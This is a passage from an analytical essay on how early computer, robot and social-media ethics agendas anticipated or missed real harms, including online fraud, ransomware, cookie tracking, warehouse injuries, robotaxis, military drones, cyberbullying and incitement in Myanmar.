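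In 1995 *Time* magazine put "cyberporn" on its cover, relying on a student's study that other researchers soon discredited. The following February Congress passed the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to show minors "indecent" or "patently offensive" material online. Lawyers had developed those standards largely for radio, television and telephone sex lines. The Supreme Court struck down the main provisions in 1997 because they would have suppressed too much lawful speech among adults and because the judges considered the internet less invasive than broadcasting. The early debate did anticipate that pornography would be easy to find online, although researchers still dispute how much harm it does. Wider worries about children's safety came later, with social media. Another section of the Act, which attracted much less public attention, freed websites from most liability for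 what their users posted. That section survived and has probably shaped the internet more than the provisions people fought over.

The dispute over the Clipper chip began with telephone tapping. Police with a warrant could listen to an ordinary call but not an encrypted one. The National Security Agency therefore designed a chip that would encrypt calls but let the government decrypt them. The government would keep a copy of every chip's key, split between two agencies, and police with a warrant could ask for both halves. The Clinton administration announced the plan in April 1993. Civil liberties groups objected to the surveillance it would allow, and companies doubted that foreigners would buy such a product. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the police's access and still use the encryption. Hardly anyone bought the chip, and the government abandoned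 it.

State surveillance happened anyway. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists documents about a mass surveillance programme. Popular Science's *Edward Snowden* describes the programme as using phone tracking and taps on undersea cables. The documents also showed that the agency collected data from internet companies. Clipper's opponents were right about the kind of harm and even the agency responsible, but their concern about the method was misplaced, since the NSA did not need a store of everyone's keys.

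The "digital divide", the gap between people with and without access to computers and networks, was Mason's access issue under a new name. The US Commerce Department measured it in 1995 by asking which households had telephones, computers and modems, and took the aim of universal service from telephone policy. This harm was anticipated and is still large, with more than two billion people offline. It may well affect more people than all online crime does, although ranking harms by money lost gives a very different order.

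### Crime among strangers

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims reported losing $17.8 million to internet crime in 2001 and $20.9 billion in 2025. Some of that increase reflects more people reporting, as complaints rose from about 50,000 to just over a million. But the average loss per complaint also rose far faster than inflation, from about $360 to $20,700.

Fraud made up about 85% of the 2025 losses. Investment fraud cost $8.6 billion, most of it in cryptocurrency schemes. In a typical scheme, a scammer makes contact through a text message, social media or a dating app, moves the conversation to a messaging service and introduces the victim to a fake trading platform. The victim sees apparent profits and sends more money. When the victim tries to withdraw funds, the scammer demands taxes and fees, then disappears. The FBI attributes these scams largely to criminal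 organisations in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. Across all types of crime, victims aged 60 or over reported $7.7 billion of the year's losses.

Online fraud was an omitted harm, and very little of it fits the 1989 memo. The victim of an investment scam sends the money willingly, nobody has to break into anything, and every computer involved may be working as its designers intended. The Internet Activities Board set out to protect machines, data and the people who relied on them for research, and it did not address strangers persuading users to hand over their savings. The Computer Ethics Institute did forbid stealing and bearing false witness by computer, but those commandments are too broad to count as forecasts, and a professional swindler would ignore them anyway.

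The board came closer to anticipating ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. A ransomware attack involves unauthorised access, disruption and the destruction of data, three of the five acts in the memo. But the board's concern was misplaced because it had the wrong attacker in mind. It appealed to users' professional responsibility and warned researchers against careless experiments, whereas ransomware gangs attack for money.

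Extortionists had the idea of ransomware early but lacked a good way to collect payment. In December 1989, eleven months after the memo, someone mailed out thousands of floppy disks with a program that made files unusable and told victims to send $189 to a post office box in Panama. In 1996, the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung showed how an attacker could encrypt files so that victims could not recover the key by analyzing the malicious program. Their forecast was good, but large payments from strangers were still slow and easy to trace or block until cryptocurrency largely removed that obstacle. Bitcoin accounted for 97% of reported ransomware transactions, according to *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), a study by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. Financial institutions reported about $4.5 billion in ransomware payments, some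 of them only attempted, between 2013 and 2024. The yearly total peaked at $1.1 billion in 2023 and fell to $734 million in 2024, after police disrupted two large gangs.

The FBI puts ransomware losses in 2025 at $32 million. The bureau says this figure normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and repairs, and that some victims report no amount. The Treasury's figure for the year before is more than twenty times as large, so a researcher who relied on the FBI's figure would wrongly conclude that ransomware hardly mattered. Neither agency counts the harm to patients when ransomware disables a hospital's computers.

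Some people did foresee serious crime online. In May 1998, seven members of a hacker group called L0pht told a Senate committee that they could bring down the internet in half an hour. The Washington Post's *These hackers warned the Internet would become a security disaster. Nobody listened* (2015) quotes Senator Fred Thompson's response, "We're going to have to do something about it," but concludes that the government missed its opportunity. L0pht had no power over the companies that sold insecure software. Those companies rarely paid when a customer's computer was broken into, and customers tended to choose products for their features and price. Even if Congress had acted on everything L0pht said, more secure computers would have done little to protect someone who trusted a fake broker.

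Consumer protection officials came closer to foreseeing fraud. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had spent years pursuing telephone swindlers, and it brought its first internet fraud case in 1994, against a man selling dubious credit-repair advice on America Online. Like computer ethicists, the FTC applied older categories to the internet, but its categories were better, judged by money lost. However, it mostly pursued swindles one at a time after they had happened, and it had little say in how engineers built the network. Ethicists who saw the internet as a successor to the data bank had no particular reason to consult people who knew about telephone sales.

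In 1989 the board's network connected fewer than 100,000 computers, and about six billion people are online now, so it would be unfair to expect the board to have predicted crime on the present scale. People writing in 1995 had less excuse, because shops were opening on the web and the FTC had already been to court.

### Why naming privacy did not protect it

All the lists from 1973 to 1992 covered privacy in some form, yet the harm grew. The *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026) from the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit that helps victims, counts more than 3,300 data compromises in 2025, a record and 79% more than five years earlier. The same group's *Malicious Insiders Surge* (2026) reports that organisations issued about 471 million notices to victims in the first half of 2026. That is more than the population of the United States, though 275 million of the notices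 came from one breach, at the company behind the education platform Canvas, and some of those victims may live elsewhere. A notice shows that someone's data was exposed, but not that anyone used it against them.

The 1973 committee identified privacy problems about two decades before the public web, so Müller's statement that "we failed" to catch them early seems wrong, at least about this committee. According to the IT Law Wiki, the committee's principles were the basis of the Privacy Act of 1974 and of later international guidelines. But Congress enacted much less than the committee had asked for.

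| Subject | The committee's recommendation in 1973 | The Privacy Act of 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Every organisation, public or private, with an automated system of personal data | Federal agencies, and contractors running record systems for them |
| New uses of data | Only with the person's informed consent | Agencies may share records without consent for a published "routine use" compatible with the original purpose, among other exceptions |
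| Enforcement | Criminal penalties, injunctions, and individual or class actions, with punitive damages | Damages mainly for actual losses from intentional or wilful violations; modest criminal fines |
| Social Security numbers | A right to refuse unless federal law authorises the request; no promotional or commercial use | Government bodies may not penalise refusal, with exceptions; no limit on businesses |

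Even inside government, the exceptions allowed a lot of reuse of personal records. Mason describes how officials compared federal employment records with lists of unpaid student loans and identified some 46,860 employees and retirees whose pay they might seize. Massachusetts sent tapes of welfare recipients' Social Security numbers to 117 banks to look for people with too much in their accounts. The committee had written its third principle to restrict this kind of reuse. Outside government, Congress regulated businesses only through separate laws on particular subjects, such as credit reports and, later, video rentals.

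Mason called the underlying danger "exposure by minute description", because each added fact makes the description of a person more revealing. Someone might let one institution hold fact A and another hold fact B, but not want anyone to hold both. Congressman Frank Horton had argued as early as 1966 that having records scattered across many places was one of the best practical protections of privacy. Both men had government data banks in mind.

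On the web, advertisers could do the combining automatically. *HTTP Cookies* (Kristol, 2001) explains how. A web server ordinarily treats each request from a browser as the first, which makes it hard to run a shopping basket. Netscape, which made the leading browser, solved this by letting the server send a small piece of text, called a cookie, that the browser stores and returns on later visits. The cookie may contain only an identifying number. But a page can also include an advertisement from another company's server. The browser contacts that server without the user noticing, receives a cookie from it, and returns the cookie whenever another site carries that company's advertisements. The company can then build a list of pages that the same browser has visited. If the user types a name into a site that shares its data, the company can attach the name to the list.

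David Kristol of Bell Labs helped edit an official cookie standard, and in February 1996 his colleagues identified these "third-party" cookies as a threat to privacy. The standard they published a year later told browser makers to block them by default. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) recounts that Netscape and Microsoft essentially ignored this and left them switched on. In Kristol's view, they did so because their paying customers were firms that profited, directly or indirectly, from tracking, rather than the people browsing.

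This case does not fit the Collingridge dilemma neatly. The web was young, the engineers understood the danger, and the remedy was to change a default setting, but the standards body could not make anyone adopt the change. Arguably, though, cookies were already becoming hard to control, because websites had been using them for over two years and advertisers had come to rely on them. Later events fit Kristol's explanation fairly well. Apple, which earns most of its money from hardware, blocked most third-party cookies when it launched its Safari browser in 2003. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, spent years planning to remove them from its Chrome browser but had abandoned the plan by 2025, although competition regulators had also raised objections.

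Europe offers partial evidence on whether a stronger American law would have prevented the tracking. The European Union has applied rules much like the 1973 principles to private companies since the 1990s, and commercial tracking flourished there too. Weak enforcement is one likely reason. Another is that the committee had designed its remedies for the record keepers of its time. It wanted every organisation to announce its systems once a year, name a responsible person and answer anyone who asked to see their file. People could use those rights with a bank, a hospital or a welfare office, but the rights are harder to use online. Someone reading the news may encounter dozens of tracking companies in a morning without learning their names, and gives "consent" by clicking a button to make a banner go away.

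The committee was also used to organisations that kept records mainly for another purpose, such as paying a benefit or approving a loan. An advertising-funded website, by contrast, has a reason to collect as much as it can, since better profiles help to pay for the service. The committee saw some of the commercial danger and recommended a ban on using Social Security numbers for promotional purposes. It worried that a single national number would let someone assemble a dossier from scattered files. Advertisers later assembled such dossiers using arbitrary numbers stored in cookies instead.

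## How robot ethics copied the research programme's own categories

Robot ethicists also inherited ideas from older computing. Veruggio's *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006), the field's main early agenda, repeats Mason's four issues. But its contributors took their headings from a plan for robotics research, so they went through the machines that European roboticists hoped to build. This is a selection effect too. An ethicist who asks what could go wrong with each machine will tend to list many harms for one that excites researchers, even if hardly anybody ends up owning it. The same ethicist may miss a harm that comes from how employers use a familiar machine.

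### From Sanremo to the Roadmap

Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian roboticist, coined the word "roboethics" in 2002 and chaired the first international symposium on the subject at Sanremo in January 2004. *The Birth of Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2005) explains that he thought the matter urgent because nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had faced the ethics of their work only under the pressure of dramatic events, and the public in many countries had then demanded strict controls or a complete halt. Veruggio and Operto, in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, later argued that roboticists should define the ethics of their research themselves, in collaboration with philosophers and lawyers.

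This resembles the thinking at Asilomar, although the Sanremo organisers were much more willing to invite outsiders. A theological institute in Rome helped run the symposium, and philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists joined the roboticists for two days of debate. One of the anthropologists, Daniela Cerqui, noticed three attitudes. Some people considered their work purely technical. Others asked whether robots would respect current social conventions, and a third group worried about long-term questions such as the gap between rich and poor countries.

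In 2005 EURON, the European Robotics Research Network, funded a project to turn this debate into a document. The organisers held a workshop in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. They chose participants for their earlier involvement in robot ethics, their "cross-cultural attitude" and their interest in applied ethics. The first criterion favoured people who had already shaped the discussion. More than 50 scientists and technologists, from the humanities as well as the sciences, contributed to the resulting Roadmap. It names thirteen fields that roboethics should involve, including theology and industrial design but not economics or occupational medicine. It also lists parliaments, industry and the mass media among the groups that should help develop roboethics, but not trade unions.

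The contributors considered only what robotics might plausibly produce within about ten years. Veruggio writes in *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, a conference paper from the same year, that they wanted to group robots by the similarity of the problems they pose for society. But their headings followed the classification in EURON's research roadmap "with few modifications". EURON had written that roadmap to identify opportunities for developing robots over the next 20 years, and nobody had designed its headings for sorting harms.

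### The problem lists

The Roadmap has a separate list of problems for each kind of robot.

| Kind of robot | Problems listed in 2006 |
|---|---|
| Humanoids | Unreliable judgement; unpredictable behaviour; tracing what a robot did; telling robots apart; accidents; takeover by criminals; replacement of people; psychological problems, including attachment and panic; use as a tool for controlling people |
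| Industrial robots | Lost jobs; technical dependability |
| Home robots and intelligent homes | Addiction (entered twice); safety, security and privacy; unpredictable learning; liability; psychological problems |
| Networked robots | Reliance of basic services on complex systems; unpredictable teams; liability; hacking; privacy |
| Outdoor robots, including road vehicles and aircraft | Over-exploitation of the planet; threats to other species; addiction; conversion to military use or other misuse |
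| Medical robots | Cost; size and functionality; dependability; a surgeon's reduced dexterity and sensation; dangerous breakdowns |
| Military robots | Inability to cope with a complex battlefield; unpredictable learning; liability; psychological problems in mixed teams; telling humans from robots; stress on "superhuman" soldiers |
| Toys, education and entertainment | Children's confusion between real and artificial; attachment to sexual robots; safety; misinformation; loss of creativity |

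Humanoids come first, with nine concerns listed. Industrial robots have two, although the contributors called industrial robotics "the main field of research, application and manufacturing". In 2006 factories around the world were using nearly a million industrial robots, while humanoids were mostly laboratory prototypes and publicity machines, as they still were when the ten-year period ended in 2016. Companies have since begun to sell humanoids, so some of the nine concerns may yet come true.

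The contrast is a little unfair, because the humanoids chapter doubled as a general one. The contributors reasoned that humanoids combine almost all the features of other robots and so would raise nearly all the same problems. The number of entries is also a crude measure of concern. But the recommendations are just as lopsided. For humanoids, the contributors asked for international rules on black-box recorders, serial numbers, encryption and limits on autonomy. For industrial robots, they asked for retraining and welfare policies to help workers change jobs, but nothing to protect the people who still worked beside the machines.

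They also wrote that robotics had not yet "had to deal with dramatic situations". But the first reported American death involving an industrial robot had occurred 27 years earlier, in 1979, according to Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*. Suresh, Konda and colleagues also cite a count of 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017, mostly of workers whom a robot struck or crushed. In Ohio they identified 1,076 injury claims over twenty years, about 85% of which involved only medical treatment or no more than a week off work.

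Safety engineers were already handling this danger, which may be why nobody at Genoa thought of it as an ethical issue. American industry had been developing standards for guarding robots since the 1980s, and the yearly number of claims in Ohio fell by about half between 2001 and 2020, though the state also lost many factory jobs. It is defensible to leave out a danger that another profession is handling, but the omission becomes a problem when the danger changes into something that profession's rules do not cover, as happened in warehouses.

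### Injuries in robotic warehouses

In a traditional warehouse, workers walk between shelves to collect the items in an order. Kiva Systems, an American company founded in 2003, built low, wheeled robots that carry the shelves to a worker at a fixed station. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 and has since deployed more than 750,000 mobile robots. The worker no longer walks for miles, but can pick items much faster and repeats the same few movements all day.

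Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, studied whether robots make warehouse work safer or more dangerous, using yearly injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. They counted an injury as severe if the worker missed days of work and as non-severe otherwise, for example if a manager moved the worker to lighter duties. Robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than traditional ones, but 77% more non-severe ones.

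The effect on total injuries depends on the mix of severe and non-severe ones. If a traditional warehouse had 100 severe and 50 non-severe injuries a year, a robotic one would have 60 and about 89 with these percentages, so the total would hardly change. If the traditional warehouse had more non-severe injuries than that, the total would rise.

The researchers then tested whether the pace of work was responsible by comparing injuries in especially busy periods, such as Black Friday and Amazon's Prime Day sale. Sprains and strains, which come from exertion, increased relative to cuts, bruises and fractures in these periods, and the increase was larger in robotic warehouses than in traditional ones. A general problem with busy periods, such as inexperienced temporary staff, should have affected both kinds of warehouse, while a general fault in the robotic buildings should have shown up all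 year. This supports the pace explanation, although Amazon did not choose at random which warehouses got robots. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that the team also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those in robotic warehouses called the job less exhausting, but some reported targets two to three times higher.

Journalists at Reveal, an investigative news organisation, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about severe injuries. According to Engadget, they found that the serious injury rate between 2016 and 2019 was 50% higher in Amazon's robotic warehouses. Much of the disagreement may come from definitions. Reveal counted an injury as serious if it led to days off or restricted duties, so many of its serious injuries would be non-severe in the academic study. This difference matters a lot at Amazon, where The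 Nation (2024) reports that 5.1 in every 100 workers had an injury that put them on light duty, against 1.6 in the rest of the industry. Amazon replied that its competitors use different reporting codes. It also says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable and lost-time injuries than its other sites.

Robots are only part of the cause of warehouse injuries, because employers set the pace of work. Carrier Management (2020) reports that in 2015 the federal safety agency warned Amazon about repeated bending and ten-hour standing shifts at a robotic warehouse in New Jersey, and suggested extra rest breaks or rotating workers between tasks. The Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), by the committee's majority staff, describes an internal Amazon project that calculated how many repetitions a worker could do before the risk of back injury became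 too high. Amazon declined to impose that limit. The company disputes the committee's account of a separate study linking pace to injuries, and told ABC News that a second team had examined the study and judged its findings invalid (*Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*).

The Roadmap omitted injuries caused by the pace of work. Its entry on "technical dependability" does not cover them, because these workers get hurt while the robots are functioning properly. The Roadmap listed the replacement of people in "dangerous, heavy, de-humanising jobs" as a benefit of industrial robots. This was partly right, since severe injuries fell, but it did not consider that the remaining jobs might become more repetitive. The omission is hard to excuse as ignorance, because ergonomists had studied repetitive strain on assembly lines for decades.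 Even a 1952 television comedy, to which the warehouse study's title refers, showed two women failing to keep up with a conveyor belt of chocolates.

### Jobs and wages

The other entry for industrial robots was lost jobs, which did happen, at least in the United States. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo made the best-known estimate in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They divided the country into local labour markets and calculated each one's exposure to robots from its initial mix of industries. A car-making town, for example, had high exposure because carmakers adopted many robots. To reduce the chance that a local slump was causing both the job losses and the robot purchases, they predicted American adoption from the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe.

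"Robots and Jobs" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that between 1990 and 2007 each additional robot per thousand US workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. This implies a loss of about 400,000 jobs, which affected many people but was small relative to a national workforce of roughly 150 million.

Later evidence is more mixed. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues used a similar method for Germany in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) and found no overall loss of jobs. New service jobs made up for the lost factory jobs, and many factory workers stayed with their employers in different roles. Studies of Spanish and French firms found that those that bought robots tended to hire more people, partly at the expense of competitors that did not. Robots displaced some workers, but the net effect seems to depend on a country's institutions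 and on whether firms use robots to expand. The Roadmap anticipated this harm and proposed a sensible remedy, retraining, but gave very little space to what may be the most widespread economic harm on its list.

### Automated cars

Road vehicles share a chapter with mining trucks, farm machines, undersea robots and spacecraft. The chapter lists four problems, and crashes are not among them. The contributors probably considered "safety" a problem for all robots, since they listed it under humanoids, but that entry is too broad to count as a forecast of road deaths.

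The deaths began soon after the ten years ended. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her nearly six seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside marked crossings. The safety driver was watching a video on a phone. Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to keep watch, has been involved in more deaths. In 2024 the American road safety regulator identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part.

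Fully driverless taxis have a much better record so far. Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The reported difference is 55 crashes, which implies about three for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. These are the company's own calculations, but it reports its crashes to federal authorities, and Quartz (2026) says the research was peer-reviewed. Quartz also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

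Waymo's figures are less informative about deaths alone. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so even human drivers would be expected to have only about three deaths over Waymo's total distance. It is also hard to assign blame from a count of deaths. In CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), Dallas police describe a man who struck a robotaxi only because another car had hit him first. Driverless cars also bring a new kind of risk because a flaw in shared software can affect thousands of vehicles at once. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo cars had driven past closed ramps into construction zones.

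The Roadmap therefore omitted crashes by automated cars, but so far these are a minor harm compared with the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year. If Waymo's results hold up elsewhere, the largest effect of automated cars on safety could be the lives they save. The Roadmap missed this too, as the chapter's list of benefits does not include safer roads.

### Drones in Ukraine

Robots have killed the most people in war, and the contributors anticipated this harm much better. For outdoor robots, they raised the "possible reconversion of civilian robots to devices for military" use, which describes fairly well what happened after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Soldiers on both sides bought small camera drones from shops and dropped grenades from them. Later they used first-person-view drones, which hobbyists had developed for racing. A pilot wearing video goggles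 flies the drone directly into a vehicle or a person. Each one costs a few hundred dollars, and Ukraine made more than two million drones in 2024.

By early 2025, Ukrainian officials were attributing about 70% of casualties on both sides to drones. Artillery would have killed some of these people anyway, so drones did not add all of these deaths to the war's total. Drones also made it possible to hunt individuals. UN human rights monitors found that short-range drones had killed 395 civilians and injured 2,635 by the end of April 2025. UN investigators concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians around Kherson amounted to crimes against humanity.

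The military chapter was less accurate. The contributors expected intelligent bombs, robot soldiers and strengthened humans, so they worried about machines that learn to behave unpredictably and about soldiers who cannot tell people from robots. In Ukraine, a person has usually chosen the target and steered the drone, although newer models can guide themselves over the last stretch. The contributors also worried that rich countries would use robots against people who had none, but drones were so cheap that both armies had them in enormous numbers. A research programme sets out what future machines should be able to do, so it gives ethicists little reason to ask what will happen when an existing machine becomes cheap.

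### Attachment without a body

The contributors' list also included specific, correct forecasts about hacking and privacy. In 2020 test versions of a robot vacuum cleaner photographed people in their homes, including a woman on the toilet, and contractors later posted some of the pictures online. In 2024 hackers took over vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shouted abuse through them. These harms have affected few people compared with the data breaches described earlier.

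More impressively, the contributors foresaw that people would become emotionally attached to machines. They listed this as a problem with humanoids and sexual robots, and recommended monitoring "the mental health of lonely people assisted by artificial environments". The harm came mainly through chatbots, which have no bodies, so the contributors had put the concern under the wrong categories.

Veruggio and Operto believed that a machine with a physical body influences the human mind more than a virtual creature does. That may be true of a single encounter, but software can reach far more people because copying it costs almost nothing. Sony had sold about 150,000 Aibo robot dogs by 2006, at more than $2,000 each, whereas hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots. A chatbot can also hold a long conversation, which probably matters more to a lonely adult than a robot dog's gestures.

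In 2006, the contributors could have found evidence that people form bonds with machines other than robots. Forty years earlier, Joseph Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a simple text program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed to find that people confided in it. The Roadmap's bibliography includes *The Media Equation*, a book about how people treat computers and televisions as if they were real people. A general list in the Roadmap even mentions "cognitive and affective bonds toward machines", without limiting these to robots. But when the contributors turned to particular products, they considered only those in the robotics programme.

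### Was science fiction to blame?

Roboticists do not seem to have simply copied their ethics agenda from science fiction. The strongest evidence is that they excluded its favourite topics (robot consciousness, free will, emotions and rights) as premature. They said that their subject was the conduct of the people who design, make and use robots. Veruggio was openly impatient with talk of robot rights, and said that human beings should all have their rights first. He also wanted to free robotics from the "magical conception" that films had encouraged.

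Still, fiction may have influenced the agenda indirectly. The contributors admitted that humanoids "answer to an old dream of humanity" as well as to practical motives, and thought this dream helped to explain the high investment. If so, stories about artificial people helped to put humanoids in the research programme, and ethicists who used the programme as a guide to the near future then put humanoids first on their agenda. The ten-year limit excluded questions about robot minds, but the ethicists still relied on researchers' optimistic estimates of when robot bodies would be ready.

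Two other lists from the same period help show how much the headings mattered. Veruggio wrote one himself in 2005, before he had EURON's classification to work from. He arranged it mostly by area of life and began with the economy and the loss of jobs to machines. The other comes from ETHICBOTS, a parallel European project that ran from 2005 to 2008. According to *The Quest for Roboethics* (Capurro, 2011), the project divided the subject by how closely people and machines are joined, from software agents to robots to implants in the body. Its issues included emotional bonds with machines, and its separate heading for software agents left more room for chatbots than the Roadmap did.

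Different headings therefore changed what ethicists were likely to notice. But neither of these lists mentions the pace of work or road crashes either, so copying EURON's categories cannot be the only reason for those omissions. Both lists came from roboticists and humanities scholars, with much the same expertise as the people at Genoa. The organisers would probably have needed to invite someone who studied workplace injuries to get warehouse injuries onto an agenda.

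## How public alarm set the early agenda for social media

Elected prosecutors set the first official agenda for social media in the United States, and they faced more pressure from voters than the robot ethicists had. At the time, many parents feared that strangers would use the new sites to find children. Public alarm creates a selection effect because officials who have to respond to it look for a harm with an identifiable culprit, whom they can arrest, sue or announce a way to keep out. It is much harder to campaign against a website that makes millions of teenagers slightly unhappier, since no single teenager can be sure that the site is to blame.

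### The attorneys general and their question

By 2006 MySpace was the most popular social networking site in the United States, and strangers could read many of its teenage users' profiles. NBC was drawing large audiences with *To Catch a Predator*, a programme in which adults posing as children lured men to a house with hidden cameras. According to the Washington Attorney General, the states pressed MySpace for changes after sexual predators "repeatedly used the site to victimize youth".

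In January 2008, after nearly two years of talks, MySpace signed an agreement with the attorneys general of 49 states and the District of Columbia, led by Roy Cooper of North Carolina and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut. In the agreement, which is reprinted in an appendix to the Internet Safety Technical Task Force's *Enhancing Child Safety & Online Technologies* (2008), MySpace promised dozens of changes to its site, such as making the profiles of users under 16 private. It also promised to organise a task force on safety tools, "with a focus on finding and developing online identity authentication tools". The attorneys general reasoned that a site that knew its users' real ages could keep adults away from children. They had settled on a preferred remedy before the task force had reviewed the risks.

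Harvard's Berkman Center, which studies the internet, directed the Task Force. Nineteen of the 29 members were companies, including MySpace, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, and most of the others were child-safety or policy groups. A board of technology experts asked vendors for products and received 40 submissions, covering age verification, filtering, text analysis and biometrics. The experts said they were cautiously optimistic, but noted that almost all of the products raised privacy or security problems. The Task Force advised the attorneys general not to endorse any of them.

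### Bullies rather than predators

The Task Force also asked a board of researchers, led by danah boyd, to find out what was happening to minors online. The board concluded that bullying and harassment, mostly by other young people, were the most frequent threats. Journalists had often reported that one in five or one in seven minors received sexual solicitations online, which suggested that large numbers of older men were soliciting them. But where the victim had some idea of the solicitor's age, 90–94% of solicitations came from other minors or young adults, according to a passage quoted in Time's *Enhancing Child Safety & Online Technologies*, a review of the report. In 69% of cases the solicitor did not try to make contact offline.

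Two members, Aristotle and IDology, rejected the conclusions. Both sold age or identity verification, so they had an obvious interest in a different answer. Still, some of their objections in the Task Force's appendix were good ones. Aristotle complained that nobody had asked MySpace for its data on more than 50,000 convicted sex offenders whom it had found on the site, and that most of the research predated social networking. IDology argued that on sites of this size even a small percentage of risk meant millions of people. Commercial interest did not always decide a member's view, however. Sentinel also sold verification, but called it a "non solution" for sites where adults and minors mix, and said it had turned down such business. (MySpace did use Sentinel's software for finding sex offenders.)

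Members with no products to sell shared some of the doubts about the evidence. WiredSafety, a volunteer charity, worried about the shortage of current research, and iKeepSafe, another safety group, noted that many of the studies used data from before 2006, when social networking took off. Enough Is Enough, which campaigns against online pornography, wanted more involvement from police officers, psychologists and parents.

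The officials who had commissioned the work disliked the result. Blumenthal attacked the report for using outdated research, but Lewis (2009) doubted that charge in *The Battle over Child Safety on the Internet*. South Carolina's attorney general, Henry McMaster, withdrew from the officials' group. Collier (2009), a co-director of one of the Task Force's member organisations, quoted his complaint in her headline, *AG says ISTTF 'creates false sense of security'*.

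The researchers were right about bullying. In surveys by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 16% of American high school students reported being bullied electronically in the past year, both in 2011 and in 2021. The harm the researchers anticipated therefore affects millions of people. They also deserve credit for correcting the public about who was hurting teenagers, which they did against the wishes of the officials who had asked for the report.

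### What the question left out

The officials had asked how technology could protect minors from harmful contact and content, and the researchers could correct their answer more easily than their question. People who start from that question think of dangers that reach children through the site, such as strangers or pornography. They don't consider how the site orders posts or its financial reasons for keeping teenagers online.

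The 2008 agreement treats advertising only as another kind of bad content. MySpace said it kept tobacco and alcohol advertisements away from young users, and it promised to talk to Google about unsuitable ones. The report discusses mental health mainly as a cause of vulnerability. The researchers found that a teenager's psychological and family circumstances predicted risk better than the use of any particular technology. That was useful for deciding whom to protect from predators and bullies, but the researchers were not studying whether ordinary use of the site could make a healthy teenager depressed.

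This omission was partly due to ignorance. Facebook had introduced its News Feed only in 2006 and did not add the "like" button until 2009, and few teenagers owned a smartphone. But psychologists had been studying compulsive internet use since the 1990s. In 2007 the psychologist B. J. Fogg taught a class at Stanford in which students designed Facebook applications to spread as fast as possible, and the applications gained millions of users within a term. The task force could have invited people who knew how design could hold attention, but it had no particular reason to, because its subject was identity checks. MySpace, which had helped write the task force's question, had no reason to suggest its own business model as a topic.

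### The philosophers' list

Philosophers faced no such pressure from voters and wrote little about predators. Shannon Vallor's *Social Networking and Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a good record of what they discussed instead. Its 2016 version has five main headings: privacy, identity and community, friendship and the good life, democracy, and cybercrime. Vallor kept all five in the current version, whose latest examples date from 2021, but changed much of the content under them.

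| Subject | 2016 version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Echo chambers, shallow debate, neglected minority opinions; possible help for popular revolts | Adds foreign manipulation of voters, conspiracy theories, false claims about COVID-19 and incitement in Myanmar |
| Feed algorithms | A brief warning that Facebook's probably put the appeal of the "user experience" above civic benefit | A fuller account of how algorithms that maximise engagement can hide disagreement |
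| Business models | Discussed mainly under privacy and democracy | Named at the outset as a separate source of ethical effects |
| Content moderators | Absent | Psychological harm to low-paid workers who screen violent images |
| Teenagers' mental health | No heading | No heading |

The 2016 list was broader than the Task Force's, and its passages on algorithms and commercial motives were good early warnings. But most of the additions concern events that had already made headlines, so philosophers were revising their agenda after the harm had occurred. Vallor acknowledges "predictive failures" by the philosophers Albert Borgmann and Hubert Dreyfus, who began writing about online life before social networking sites existed. Dreyfus thought people went online to play with identities without risking anything, but people now lose their jobs over what they post under their own names.

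Philosophers also neglected some harms. Vallor says they generally chose topics "less amenable to empirical measurement" than well-being, which left teenagers' moods to psychologists. The 2016 version lists "child exploitation" and "cyberextortion" among a dozen crimes, but she adds that philosophers have tended to leave the details to social scientists, police and security firms.

### Incitement in Myanmar

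The deadliest harm that people have linked to social media took place in Myanmar, far from the attorneys general and their voters. Hardly anyone there was online in 2008. Around 2014 the price of a SIM card fell from hundreds of dollars to about $1.50, and millions of people got their first phone, often with Facebook already on it. Soldiers and nationalist monks used the site to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières estimated that at least 6,700 Rohingya died violently in the first month.

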